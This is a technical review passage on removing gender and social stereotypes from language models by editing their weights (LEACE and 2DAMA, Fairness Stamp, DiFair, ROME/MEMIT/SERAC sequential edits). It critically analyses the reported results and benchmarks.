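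### Erasing a signal with LEACE

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to remove the stereotype and keep the factual signal. They argue that a model needs factual information about gender, for example to name the first woman to win a Nobel Prize or to keep using the pronouns a user has asked for. Their new method, 2DAMA, first replaces partial least squares with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023).

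LEACE looks for the smallest change to a vector $X$ that removes its covariance with an unwanted signal $Z$:

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|PX - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{Cov}(PX, Z) = 0$$

The solution is

$$P^* = I - M^{+}\,\Pi\,M$$

The matrix $M$ rescales $X$ so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. $\Pi$ projects the rescaled $X$ onto the directions that covary with $Z$, and $M^{+}$ reverses the rescaling.

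Suppose that $X$ has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and that their covariances with the stereotype are 2 and 1. The formula gives

$$P^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ -0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $P^*$ by the covariances $(2, 1)$ gives $(0, 0)$, as required. An ordinary perpendicular projection that removes the direction $(2, 1)$ would also make both covariances zero, but it would change $X$ by a mean square of 3.4, compared with 2.5 for LEACE.

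Limisiewicz and colleagues apply this to the layer's outputs and multiply the result into the down-projection, as in DAMA. LEACE also determines from the data how many directions to remove, whereas the user of DAMA has to set that number in advance. The guarantee covers only linear relationships in the outputs of the edited layers, so the stereotype can still reach the pronoun through other layers or in a nonlinear form.

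### Which directions to spare

To identify factual gender, they added prompts with 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" to the prompts with 219 stereotyped occupations. They state a theorem that erasing the stereotype leaves the covariance with factual gender unchanged if the two signals are independent of each other given the vector $X$ and covary with $X$ along perpendicular directions.

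They call the first condition "strong and unlikely to hold" and give up the guarantee in the practical method. The perpendicular condition isn't sufficient either. In the example above, a factual signal with covariances 1 and −2 would be perpendicular to the stereotype's, but LEACE would change its covariances to 2.5 and −1.25. The published proof assumes that the rescaling matrix $M$ preserves right angles, which it generally doesn't.

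2DAMA splits the covariance with both signals into separate dimensions and decides whether to erase each one using a threshold $t$, usually 0.05. The paper describes the rule as erasing dimensions whose covariance with factual gender is $t$ times higher than their covariance with the stereotype. Taken literally, this would erase nearly everything and spare only dimensions with almost no factual signal, which is the opposite of the method's purpose.

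The results point to the reverse rule. The caption of a figure explains that the method preserves a dimension when its covariance with the stereotype is below the threshold, and the dimensions it preserved did carry much of the factual signal and almost none of the stereotype. The method also worked with $t = 1$, which makes most sense if the threshold applies to a ratio. The rule is therefore probably to erase a dimension when

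$$\text{stereotypical variance} > t \times \text{factual variance}$$

For example, take a dimension with a stereotypical variance of 0.02 and a factual variance of 0.90. The ratio is about 0.02, so 2DAMA keeps it. A dimension with variances of 0.10 and 0.80 has a ratio of 0.125, so 2DAMA erases it at $t = 0.05$ but keeps it at $t = 1$. A higher threshold preserves more factual gender information but also leaves more of the stereotype.

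### How much factual gender 2DAMA keeps

They tested DAMA, DAMA with LEACE, and 2DAMA on three newer models. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced the two coefficients. The last column divides the factual loss by the stereotypical reduction, so a lower number is better.

| Model | Method | Fall in stereotypical coefficient | Fall in factual coefficient | Factual loss per unit of reduction |
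|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA | 38% | 34% | 0.89 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 50% | 45% | 0.91 |
| | 2DAMA | 45% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA | 59% | 50% | 0.85 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |
| | 2DAMA | 51% | 36% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA | 74% | 73% | 0.99 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 68% | 53% | 0.78 |
| | 2DAMA | 47% | 37% | 0.80 |

Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that 2DAMA preserves factual gender to a significant extent. On Llama 2 7B, however, it kept less of the factual signal than plain DAMA (a coefficient of 0.187 against 0.205) while removing more of the stereotype, and the trade-off between the two was almost the same for all three methods. On Llama 3 8B, 2DAMA kept the most factual gender, but mainly because it was a weaker edit. Its trade-off was slightly worse than that of DAMA with LEACE, which does not spare factual directions. Sparing those directions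 clearly helped only on Llama 2 13B.

DAMA's effect also varied between closely related models. It reduced the stereotypical coefficient by 102% in LLaMA 7B and by 38% in Llama 2 7B, although it apparently changed the same nine layers and removed the same number of directions in both. The paper reporting these results does not discuss the difference. Applying DAMA to a new model may therefore require a new search for settings, even when tracing identifies similar layers.

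In Llama 3 8B, DAMA left a stereotypical coefficient only half as large as 2DAMA did, but 2DAMA reduced the WinoBias gap slightly more, from 36.8 to 18.7 points, compared with 20.3 for DAMA. DAMA also increased the model's general preference for "he", the constant $b$, from 0.082 to 0.144, while 2DAMA lowered it to 0.051.

2DAMA slightly reduced the models' general ability. The perplexity of Llama 2 7B rose from 21.3 to 23.7, and Limisiewicz and colleagues add in the published version that its MMLU accuracy fell from 35.5% to 34.0%. Llama 3 8B lost 3.6 points, probably on ARC-Easy (the column labels for the Easy and Challenge sets appear to be swapped). The researchers suspect that they edited too many of its layers.

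### The same layers, different directions

Limisiewicz and colleagues split the signals into dimensions, which let them measure how stereotypical and factual gender are arranged within the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B. Factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions with high covariance, while the stereotype was spread over many dimensions, each with low covariance. This pattern appeared in every edited layer, which supports the poster's claim that the two signals share layers.

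At layer 26, for example, 2DAMA erased 712 dimensions and preserved 12. This removed 99.6% of the covariance with the stereotype and 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender, so the 12 preserved dimensions held about 30% of the factual signal. Across the 12 layers, 2DAMA removed 54.0% to 69.4% of the factual covariance and always about 99% of the stereotypical covariance.

Choosing a different layer within this range would therefore not separate the signals, though choosing directions within a layer can partly separate them. The researchers did not make the same measurement at the early site, so it is unclear whether the signals overlap less there.

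These figures also show that the traced site contributes to the bias but is far from its only source. 2DAMA erased about 99% of the stereotype's linear signal from the feed-forward outputs of 12 layers, yet the whole model's stereotypical coefficient fell by only 51%. The rest of the bias must reach the pronoun by another route, such as the early feed-forward layers and the attention layers that carry their output forward, or through relationships that LEACE doesn't remove.

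### Translation into German, Czech and Russian

Factual gender matters more when translating from English into German or Czech, which mark gender in many places where English does not. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited 11 mid-upper layers of ALMA-R 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained for translation. The prompts asked for translations of sentences such as "The salesperson is not working today", and the model then had to choose between a male and a female form of "the".

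WinoMT, a test built from sentences like those in WinoBias, measures how often the translation gives an occupation the correct gender. The table shows, in points, the stereotype gap between results for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and the gender gap between results for male and female people.

| Method | German, stereotype gap | German, gender gap | Czech, stereotype gap | Czech, gender gap |
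|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, $t = 0.05$ | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, $t = 1$ | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

All three edits reduced the stereotype gap, but most made the translation less even-handed between men and women. In Czech, DAMA with LEACE increased the gender gap from 2.1 to 17.7 points. A threshold that spared more factual directions reduced it to 7.2, still more than three times the original. In German, the same threshold overcorrected and left women with a 10-point advantage. The paper presents these results as evidence that sparing factual gender is necessary for fair translation. That seems right for Czech, but no single threshold suited both languages.

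2DAMA at $t = 0.05$ slightly reduced the quality of translation into German and Czech. The chrF score, which compares the characters in a translation with those in a human one, fell from 58.1 to 54.8 for German and from 53.8 to 49.9 for Czech. The quality of translation into English hardly changed.

They also edited the model with prompts in one language and tested it in another. German prompts reduced the Czech stereotype gap to 15.1 points, compared with 17.2 for Czech prompts. With English, German and Czech prompts together, the Russian gap fell from 10.2 to 1.3, though the editing data contained no Russian. The model apparently uses some of the same directions for gender stereotypes in several languages. However, the gender gap increased in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in Russian it rose from 25.7 to over 31 points with every set of prompts. One cross-language result also conflicts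 with the table above, giving a stereotype gap of 14.4 instead of 22.6 for German prompts tested in German, apparently with the same settings.

### An independent test

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Mediator*, compared DAMA with their own method and five others on BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including age, gender and religion. Each question has a short context that either gives the answer or leaves it open, and one of the three options is "Unknown". A score of 0 means the model's errors don't lean towards or against the stereotype, and 100 means every answer other than "Unknown" follows it.

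DAMA had little effect. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the average size of the score across the nine attributes went from 6.5 to 6.4 when the context gave the answer, and from 4.7 to 4.4 when it did not. For gender, the score rose from 1.89 to 2.06 when the context gave the answer and fell from 0.78 to 0.32 when it did not. Fairness Mediator, which adjusts feed-forward outputs as the model runs instead of changing its weights, reduced the two nine-attribute averages by 84% and 80%.

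This test is hard for DAMA and not entirely fair. Xiao and colleagues trained it on their own prompts, such as "The violence was carried out by a", with names of social groups as the possible next words, but DAMA's creators had designed and tuned it for pronouns after occupations. The unedited model also showed very little gender bias on BBQ, so DAMA had little to correct in the area where it should do best. Still, these results don't support its creators' suggestion that the method would extend easily to other biases.

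DAMA was also slow to train. On Llama 2 13B it took an average of 3,171 minutes per attribute, compared with 908 for LoRA fine-tuning on rebalanced text. The DAMA poster, however, describes the method as more efficient than fine-tuning. DAMA had little effect on general knowledge, lowering MMLU scores by an average of 0.15 points across four models.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the layers that encode stereotypes. They trained a probe on each feed-forward layer's output at the last prompt token to predict which social groups the model would name. Probe accuracy generally rose in the middle and later layers and often fell in the last two. For physical appearance, the nine layers with the most accurate probes, out of 32, were 19 to 22, 24 and 27 to 30, close to the range that DAMA edits.

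The agreement only weakly supports editing there, because a probe measures only whether information is present. Near the end of the network, the vector at the last prompt token has to contain the word the model is about to produce, so a probe will read it well in those layers wherever the association came from.

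## Adding a small network at the traced layer: Fairness Stamp and its test of retained knowledge

DAMA removed most of LLaMA 7B's response to words that are male or female by definition. In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such losses by making retained knowledge part of the training objective. Their method, Fairness Stamp, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network beside one feed-forward layer, which they choose by causal tracing. They also built a test of how much commonsense knowledge about social groups remains after an edit, and tried the edit at every layer of one model.

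### Tracing with "dad" in place of "mom"

Fairness Stamp represents a bias as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Mom", "is more likely to" and "take care of the child". To trace the bias, the method stores the hidden states from the prompt with "Mom", then replaces "Mom" with "Dad" instead of adding noise. With "Dad" still in the prompt, it restores the stored state of one layer at a time and measures how much of the object's original probability returns. It averages these indirect effects over all the biases and edits the single layer with the largest average.

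Swapping words keeps the input natural, as it did for Vig and colleagues. But "mom" and "dad" differ by definition as well as by stereotype. Restoring the state for "mom" can bring back anything the model associates with mothers, including that they give birth, so a high indirect effect doesn't show that a layer holds the stereotype in particular.

Limisiewicz and colleagues restored one feed-forward output at one token, so they measured a separate effect for each combination of layer and token. Chen and colleagues chose only a layer, and their papers differ on what they restored. The main paper refers to a layer's hidden states, which would normally mean the running vectors. Its first version, *Editable Fairness* (2024), adds that they restored these at the subject's tokens. An earlier paper on the method, *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (2024),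 describes restoring each feed-forward layer separately.

The difference matters because restoring running vectors would give the largest effects at the first and last layers whatever the model had learned. In a next-word predictor, the two prompts differ only at the subject. Restoring the subject's running vector after the first layer brings back nearly the whole biased run. Restoring it later has less effect because attention has already copied information about "dad" to other tokens. At the token where the model makes its prediction, the effect is largest at the last layer, because restoring the running vector there brings back the entire prediction.

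The layer that Chen and colleagues selected by tracing was either the first or the last in every model. They selected the last layer in BERT, a masked model with 12 layers (layer 11), and in GPT-2 XL (layer 47), and the first (layer 0) in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama 2 7B. Restoring feed-forward outputs alone would not guarantee this pattern, so it may reflect the models as well as the method. In BERT, however, restoring the last layer at "mom" can't affect a word predicted at another token, because no attention layer follows. BERT's peak at that layer must therefore come from cases in which they restored the predicted token itself.

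The GPT-2 XL result also differs from that of Cai and colleagues, who found the strongest feed-forward effects in early layers at the occupation word. They used noise, ten-layer windows and the pronoun gap, any of which could explain the difference.

### A second network beside the feed-forward layer

Fairness Stamp adds the output of a new two-layer network to the output of the chosen feed-forward layer:

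$$\text{FFN}'(h) = \text{FFN}(h) + \text{ReLU}(h K'^{\top})\,V'$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. If each hidden unit is a memory cell, as Geva and colleagues proposed, the edit gives the layer 1,024 more cells. $K'$ holds their patterns and $V'$ their stored vectors. A new cell contributes only when the input matches its pattern, so the added network can correct the layer's output for some inputs and leave it almost unchanged for others, which DAMA's projection can't do.

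In BERT, the new network has 1.6 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the model. For Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues report that the new network has 90 million. That corresponds to roughly 11,000 cells, so the network was apparently about ten times wider than the 1,024 cells the paper describes.

They train only the new network, on a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_e + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{s1} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{s2}$$

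- $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the average absolute difference between the probabilities of two paired statements, for example that mom and that dad is more likely to take care of the child.
- $\mathcal{L}_{s1}$ penalizes changes to the model's other predictions on the same prompts.
- $\mathcal{L}_{s2}$ penalizes changes to its predictions on short prompts such as "Mom is", to keep its view of each group.

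The last two losses use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss weights are $\alpha = 40$ and $\beta = 0.1$. During training, Fairness Stamp also puts short generated texts such as "My father told me that" before the prompts, so that the correction does not depend on one context.

The published formula for $\mathcal{L}_{s1}$ covers every object, including the one whose probability has to change. If that object had a probability of 0.30 after "mom" and 0.10 after "dad", applying this loss to both prompts would penalize balancing so heavily that the best solution would close only about 4% of the gap. The earlier paper describes the loss as preserving the predictions for other objects, which avoids the conflict and fits the large reported effects.

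### Who gives birth to the child?

Chen and colleagues created a benchmark called BiaScope to test what knowledge an edit leaves intact. GPT-4 wrote commonsense statements about social groups, and human annotators checked each one. For example, the mom, not the dad, gives birth to the child. An editing method that makes "mom" and "dad" interchangeable will get this wrong.

The retention score is the percentage of these statements on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original:

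$$\text{retention score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{statements with an unchanged answer}}{\text{all statements}}$$

BiaScope also includes reworded biases, such as "Mom is more likely to raise the child". The paraphrase stereotype score is the percentage of these on which the edited model prefers the biased version to the unbiased one. Its target is 50, as for the ordinary stereotype score. This score helps detect edits that keep all the model's knowledge but reduce the bias only in the exact sentences used for training.

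Some of the statements are less clear-cut than the one about birth, including published examples about average lifespan, muscle mass and the risk of certain scalp conditions. These describe tendencies in a group, as many stereotypes do, so the score depends partly on how GPT-4 and the annotators separated knowledge from bias.

The retention score compares the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, so it doesn't measure whether the answers are true. The unedited model scores 100 by definition, even if it predicts that dads give birth, and an edit that corrected this mistake would lower the score. An edit that does nothing also scores 100. A high retention score is therefore good evidence for an edit only when the stereotype score has also changed.

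### Gender results in BERT

The table shows the results for gender, with the stereotype score measured on StereoSet. The language modelling score is the percentage of StereoSet comparisons in which the model ranks a sensible completion above an unrelated one.

| Method | Stereotype score | Paraphrase stereotype score | Retention score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60.28 | 59.17 | 100.00 | 84.17 |
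| Counterfactual data augmentation | 59.61 | 57.56 | 75.00 | 83.08 |
| INLP | 56.66 | 54.15 | 66.67 | 80.63 |
| AutoDebias | 59.65 | 57.64 | 58.33 | 86.28 |
| ROME | 60.02 | 58.12 | 97.22 | 84.49 |
| MEMIT | 59.64 | 58.08 | 93.75 | 84.10 |
| Fairness Stamp | 51.16 | 50.80 | 95.83 | 86.30 |

INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection) repeatedly removes directions from which a classifier can predict gender. AutoDebias searches for prompts on which the model treats two groups most differently, then trains the model to treat them alike. Both methods changed the answers to at least a third of the commonsense statements, though AutoDebias hardly changed the stereotype score.

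ROME and MEMIT kept nearly all the answers but also nearly all the stereotypes, so their retention scores are weak evidence of how selective they are. Chen and colleagues adapted the objectives of both methods to fairness but left the other settings unchanged, although both methods were designed for next-word predictors. On race, MEMIT lowered the CrowS-Pairs stereotype score from 62.33 to 55.15, but its retention score fell to 80.33. Fairness Stamp lowered the stereotype score to 52.54 with a retention score of 89.58.

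The retention test appears to be small. Nearly all the BERT gender scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the test has 48 statements or a small multiple of 48. If it has 48, MEMIT and Fairness Stamp differ by a single statement. The losses from INLP and AutoDebias would be 16 and 20 statements, which are too large to dismiss as an effect of the test's size.

Fairness Stamp also had an advantage on the stereotype tests. Chen and colleagues took its training biases from six existing datasets, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and describe no held-out portion. Counterfactual data augmentation and INLP do not train on the test biases. The paraphrase stereotype score is a partial check on this advantage. At 50.80, it shows that the edit carried over to new wording, but a reworded training bias is an easier test than a bias that was not in the training data.

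Training without the two retention losses gave a stereotype score of 47.92 but a retention score of only 52.38. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{s1}$, which keeps the other predictions on the same prompts, raised retention to 92.86 and accounted for most of the improvement. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{s2}$ raised it to 95.83.

Even with all three losses, directly fine-tuning the weights of layer 11 gave a retention score of 52.08 and cut the language modelling score to 62.43. Fine-tuning the whole model did about as badly. Editing the same layer could therefore give very good or very poor retention, depending on the editing method.

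The researchers also trained on four datasets in sequence. The StereoSet stereotype score stayed between 49.84 and 52.12, and retention never fell below 92.35. They take this as evidence that later edits preserve earlier ones. But the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 53.46 after that dataset's edit to 56.60 after the next edit, close to the unedited model's 57.25.

### DiFair: separating gender knowledge from gender bias

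*DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) had already tested whether debiasing removes useful knowledge about gender. Its benchmark contains 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word masked. In 984 of them, another word determines the gender of the missing one, as when a masked pronoun refers to "my sister", while nothing in the other 1,522 determines the missing word's gender.

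For each sentence, they take the most probable male word and the most probable female word and calculate the absolute difference $d$ between their probabilities. With $\bar d$ for the average difference, the scores are

$$\text{gender-specific} = \bar d_{\text{specific}} \qquad \text{gender-neutral} = 1 - \bar d_{\text{neutral}}$$

Both scores should be high, because the model should favour one gender when the sentence specifies it (the first score) and neither when the sentence leaves it open (the second). Their harmonic mean, the gender invariance score, is low if either is low. A human annotator scored 93.85 out of 100.

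Three of the methods tested in BERT-base also appear in the BiaScope results. Dropout here means further training with more of the network's units randomly switched off.

| Method | Gender-specific score | Gender-neutral score | Gender invariance score | BiaScope retention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 | 100.00 |
| Dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 | 87.50 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 | 75.00 |
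| AutoDebias | 13.91 | 91.80 | 24.16 | 58.33 |

The two benchmarks rank the three methods in the same order, with AutoDebias losing the most knowledge. This agreement makes the small BiaScope set more credible as a rough guide.

An edit with no effect would get the maximum retention score, but it would leave BERT's DiFair score at 60.82, well below the human score. DiFair also detects a loss of confidence. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that after AutoDebias, the model still had a gendered word among its ten most probable words for 93.29% of the gender-specific sentences, down from 98.07%. The gap in probability between the male and female words had shrunk much more. The retention score might miss this change if the top answer stayed the same.

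However, an absolute difference doesn't show whether the model favours the correct gender. If the model gave "he" 0.90 and "she" 0.05 for a pronoun that refers to "my sister", the sentence would add 0.85 to the gender-specific score, the same as if the two probabilities were swapped. The factual coefficient used to evaluate DAMA is signed, so it avoids this problem. The gender-neutral score can also rise simply because the model uses fewer gendered words, and the pronoun gap has a similar problem.

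They also criticize the kind of stereotype score that Chen and colleagues use. A model can reach 50 by strongly preferring the stereotype in half of the sentences and its opposite in the other half. Fairness Stamp's first loss works against this by pushing the two probabilities in every pair closer together, but Chen and colleagues do not report the size of the remaining differences. DiFair would have been a suitable additional test, since it was made for masked models like BERT.

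### GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama 2

Fairness Stamp was less effective in the next-word predictors. The table gives the gender results on StereoSet.

| Model | Traced layer | Stereotype score | Retention score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 62.65 → 54.91 | 82.14 | 91.01 → 89.42 |
| GPT-2 XL | 47 | 68.70 → 60.50 | 85.71 | 92.79 → 89.14 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0 | 70.40 → 60.97 | 90.48 | 93.47 → 84.49 |
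| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 66.28 → 55.70 | 78.57 | 88.83 → 86.89 |

The edit removed 89% of the stereotype score's excess over 50 in BERT, 65% in Llama 2, 61% in GPT-2 and about 45% in the other two models. Llama 2's answers also changed on more than a fifth of the commonsense statements. SentenceDebias, an older projection method, reached a stereotype score of 56.05 with 71.43% retention in GPT-2, so Fairness Stamp had a smaller advantage there than in BERT. Chen and colleagues tested no other methods on the three larger models.

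They acknowledge that larger models are harder to debias and suggest that this is because the knowledge in them is more intricate. Tracing may also have picked a worse layer in these models, but they ran the full layer comparison only in BERT.

### Editing every layer of BERT

For this comparison, they trained a Fairness Stamp at each layer of BERT in turn. They report three patterns:

- At layers 1 to 5, the edit did not lower the stereotype score.
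- At layers 6 to 10, it lowered the stereotype score but also significantly lowered the retention score.
- At layer 11, which had the largest average indirect effect, it gave the best results for both stereotyping and retention.

They plot these results without listing the values, so it is hard to tell exactly how far layer 11 leads. They conclude that BERT stores social bias in layer 11 and that tracing can find it.

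This comparison is more thorough than the one by Cai and colleagues, who tried three ranges of layers. Training a separate network for each layer also partly addresses Wang and Veitch's concern that an edit designed for one location may do badly elsewhere. However, the loss weights and network size were apparently chosen for layer 11, and other settings might have improved retention at layers 6 to 10.

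But the comparison doesn't show that tracing is better than a fixed choice of layer. Always editing BERT's last layer would have given the same result without tracing. An edit there could work best even if earlier layers had produced the bias, because the new network acts at every token, including the masked one, and no later blocks can distort its correction.

Tracing pointed to the first layer in some models and the last in others, which a single rule for all models would not have predicted. Editing the first and the last layer separately in both Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL would have tested that prediction. In Llama 2, Chen and colleagues tried only layer 0, layers 0 and 1, and layers 0 to 2. The stereotype score stayed between 55.42 and 55.78, while the language modelling score fell from 86.89 to 81.19. Adding neighbouring layers therefore did not help, but editing layer 15 or layer 31 alone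 might have worked better than editing layer 0.

When they used the same kind of network to edit facts in GPT-J, they did no tracing. They adopted MEMIT's choice of layers 3 to 8 and got similar results, installing 95.1% of the new answers compared with MEMIT's 96.7%.

For the layer comparison, the researchers also averaged the traces over all the biases and evaluated one edited model for each layer, so the comparison can't show whether a stereotype's own trace predicts how well editing it works. Hase and colleagues had found that a fact's own trace explained almost none of the variation in edit success once they accounted for the layer, and the same could be true of stereotypes.

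Chen and colleagues did have the traces for such a test. They counted how often each layer had the strongest trace for an individual bias:

| Dataset | Biases traced | Strongest at layer 11 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 771 | 537 | 69.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 262 | 168 | 64.1% |
| WinoBias | 1,584 | 814 | 51.4% |

According to the first version of the paper, the other 234 StereoSet biases were spread over all the remaining layers, with 53 at layer 0 and 42 at layer 10. The researchers acknowledge that the best layer may vary between datasets and suggest editing several layers, as MEMIT does. They do not compare how well the edit works on biases traced to layer 11 with how well it works on those traced elsewhere.

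The overall result weakly suggests that the edit at layer 11 may also have worked on biases whose strongest trace was elsewhere. If the edit had brought the biases traced to layer 11 to a stereotype score of exactly 50 and left the others at the original 60.28, the combined score would have been about 53.1. The actual score was 51.16. The same score could arise if the edit pushed the biases traced to layer 11 below 50, or if the two groups had different scores to begin with. Editing each of the 234 biases separately at layer 11 and at its own traced layer would distinguish these possibilities.

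## Applying general-purpose knowledge editors to many stereotypes

LSDM, DAMA and Fairness Stamp are new methods designed for social bias. Another approach is to treat every stereotype as a wrong fact and correct it with an existing editor. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested seven editors this way in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*. The best editors nearly always succeeded at a single edit, but long sequences of edits seriously damaged most of the models.

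### Turning a stereotyped sentence into an edit

Yan and colleagues used pairs of sentences from StereoSet. In one pair, the stereotyped sentence is "The guitarist looked so cool playing for the audience", and the other sentence has "nerdy" instead of "cool". They kept only the pairs where the unedited model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. For Llama 2 7B, this left 929 pairs to edit: 393 about race, 379 about professions, 113 about gender and 44 about religion.

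Factual editors need a prompt that ends with a subject, and a target to put after it. Yan and colleagues used the text through the subject ("The guitarist") as the prompt and the rest of the less stereotyped sentence as the target. This works for any kind of bias, but the targets average about ten tokens, compared with one or two for a typical fact, even though only the word "nerdy" matters in the guitarist example.

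The goal also differs from that of LSDM, which is to make two pronouns equally likely. Here an edit succeeds if it makes the less stereotyped sentence more probable than the other, even if the difference is large. A model with a perfect success rate would therefore have a stereotype score of 0 on these pairs, while the usual target is 50.

### One edit at a time

Five of the editors change the model's weights: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer, a version of fine-tuning that limits how much any weight can change, and MEND, which trains a small network to turn a gradient into a weight update. The other two leave the weights unchanged. SERAC stores edits in a memory and uses a separate model for any input that seems to fall under one of them. IKE puts examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt.

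For ROME and fine-tuning, Yan and colleagues edited layer 5 in Llama 2 and layer 17 in GPT-2 XL. They chose these layers by following earlier work on facts, not by tracing stereotypes, and they did not try other layers. We therefore can't tell from their results whether tracing finds the best layer to edit.

The table gives the percentages for single edits. "Facts kept" is the share of unrelated factual prompts, such as "DiskCopy, a product manufactured by", on which the prediction stayed the same. For the two transfer tests, GPT-3.5 wrote three rewordings of each sentence. The forward test requires the edited sentence to be more probable than every rewording of the stereotyped one. The backward test also requires every rewording of the edited sentence to be more probable than every rewording of the stereotyped one.

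| Editor | Success, Llama 2 | Facts kept, Llama 2 | Forward transfer, Llama 2 | Backward transfer, Llama 2 | Success, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 40.04 | 97.25 | 44.03 | 1.72 | 15.91 |
| Restricted fine-tuning | 3.78 | 98.57 | 20.86 | 0.00 | 3.78 |
| MEND | 91.71 | 96.73 | 81.38 | 6.24 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 95.80 | 97.38 | 94.62 | 4.95 | 82.27 |
| MEMIT | 94.19 | 98.82 | 88.16 | 3.12 | 39.77 |
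| SERAC | 99.25 | 99.62 | 97.95 | 2.80 | 100.00 |
| IKE | 100.00 | 74.32 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |

The figures for restricted fine-tuning are identical for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 on every measure, which looks like a copying error. MEND and MEMIT did far worse on GPT-2 XL than on Llama 2, so success on one model didn't reliably predict success on the other.

The forward test is easy to pass because the editor has just raised the probability of that exact sentence. The backward test better measures whether the edit changed the stereotype or only one way of expressing its opposite, and no editor passed it more than 6.24% of the time. However, the test is so strict that a model with no preference, ranking the six rewordings at random, would pass only about 5% of the time. The low scores show that the edits did not reverse the stereotype in other wordings, but they can't show whether the edits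 weakened it.

### Hundreds of edits in sequence

Yan and colleagues then applied the edits one after another to the same model. They left out IKE, which supports only single edits. They did not apply all the edits in one batch, although MEMIT was designed for batches.

After several hundred edits, the success rate on stereotypes already edited fell to about 40% for every editor except SERAC, which stayed near 100%. With ROME, MEMIT and MEND, the share of facts kept dropped considerably after more than 32 edits. The next table shows the effect on CrowS-Pairs and on three broader tests: OpenBookQA and WinoGrande for knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA for truthfulness.

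| Editor | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | OpenBookQA | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama 2 | 66.91 | 31.40 | 69.14 | 38.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.92 | 13.13 | 49.51 | 48.98 |
| Restricted fine-tuning | 64.78 | 31.33 | 68.56 | 39.14 |
| MEND | 52.69 | 15.20 | 50.72 | 49.14 |
| ROME | 47.47 | 14.53 | 50.07 | 50.04 |
| MEMIT | 42.12 | 14.87 | 50.75 | 48.55 |
| SERAC | 54.46 | 17.60 | 38.74 | 51.93 |

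The target score on CrowS-Pairs is 50, and MEMIT's 42.12 is further from it than the scores for fine-tuning, ROME, MEND and SERAC. Yan and colleagues describe MEMIT's result as the best because it is the lowest.

The scores near 50 may not indicate success either. WinoGrande questions have two options, so the models edited with fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT were doing no better than guessing. A model that can't tell sensible sentences from bad ones would also score about 50 on CrowS-Pairs, where it chooses between two sentences, so the stereotype score alone can't show whether a model is fair or broken.

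The TruthfulQA scores may also reflect damage to the models. Restricted fine-tuning, which did little damage, hardly changed the score. The other five editors all brought it close to 50, a score that a damaged model could get by spreading its probability evenly over true and false answers. Yan and colleagues instead suggest that removing stereotypes made the models more truthful, and that stereotyping and truthfulness may be connected inside the model.

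SERAC did badly on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande even though it doesn't change the original weights. Perhaps it wrongly matched many test questions to stored edits and sent them to the separate model it uses for edits. Only restricted fine-tuning preserved Llama 2's abilities, but it removed little of the bias.

Batch edits may do less harm. Cai and colleagues put 5,980 corrections into LSDM at once and found almost no loss on general tests. But their edits concerned only pronouns and used averaged values for each occupation, so batching may not explain the better result.

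### Did the edits help with other stereotypes?

Yan and colleagues also edited one kind of stereotype and tested the effect on the others. They conclude that debiasing carries over from one kind to another, with success rates of around 30%. The table shows the percentage of profession stereotypes that each editor reversed after it edited each kind.

| Stereotypes edited | MEMIT | ROME | SERAC | Restricted fine-tuning |
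|---|---|---|---|---|
| 393 about race | 35.62 | 34.04 | 28.23 | 21.90 |
| 113 about gender | 32.98 | 30.87 | 28.23 | 17.41 |
| 44 about religion | 36.15 | 38.52 | 27.97 | 1.85 |
| 379 about professions | 33.25 | 44.06 | 97.89 | 20.05 |

With MEMIT, 44 edits about religion reversed more profession stereotypes than 379 edits about professions did. Random damage to the model explains this better than transfer from religion to professions does. The researchers had selected only pairs on which the model preferred the stereotype, so the success rate started at zero and could only rise. An edit that made the model's preferences more random would reverse some of these pairs without specifically affecting bias. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to include pairs on which the model originally preferred the less stereotyped sentence, or to make the same number of edits to unrelated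 facts.

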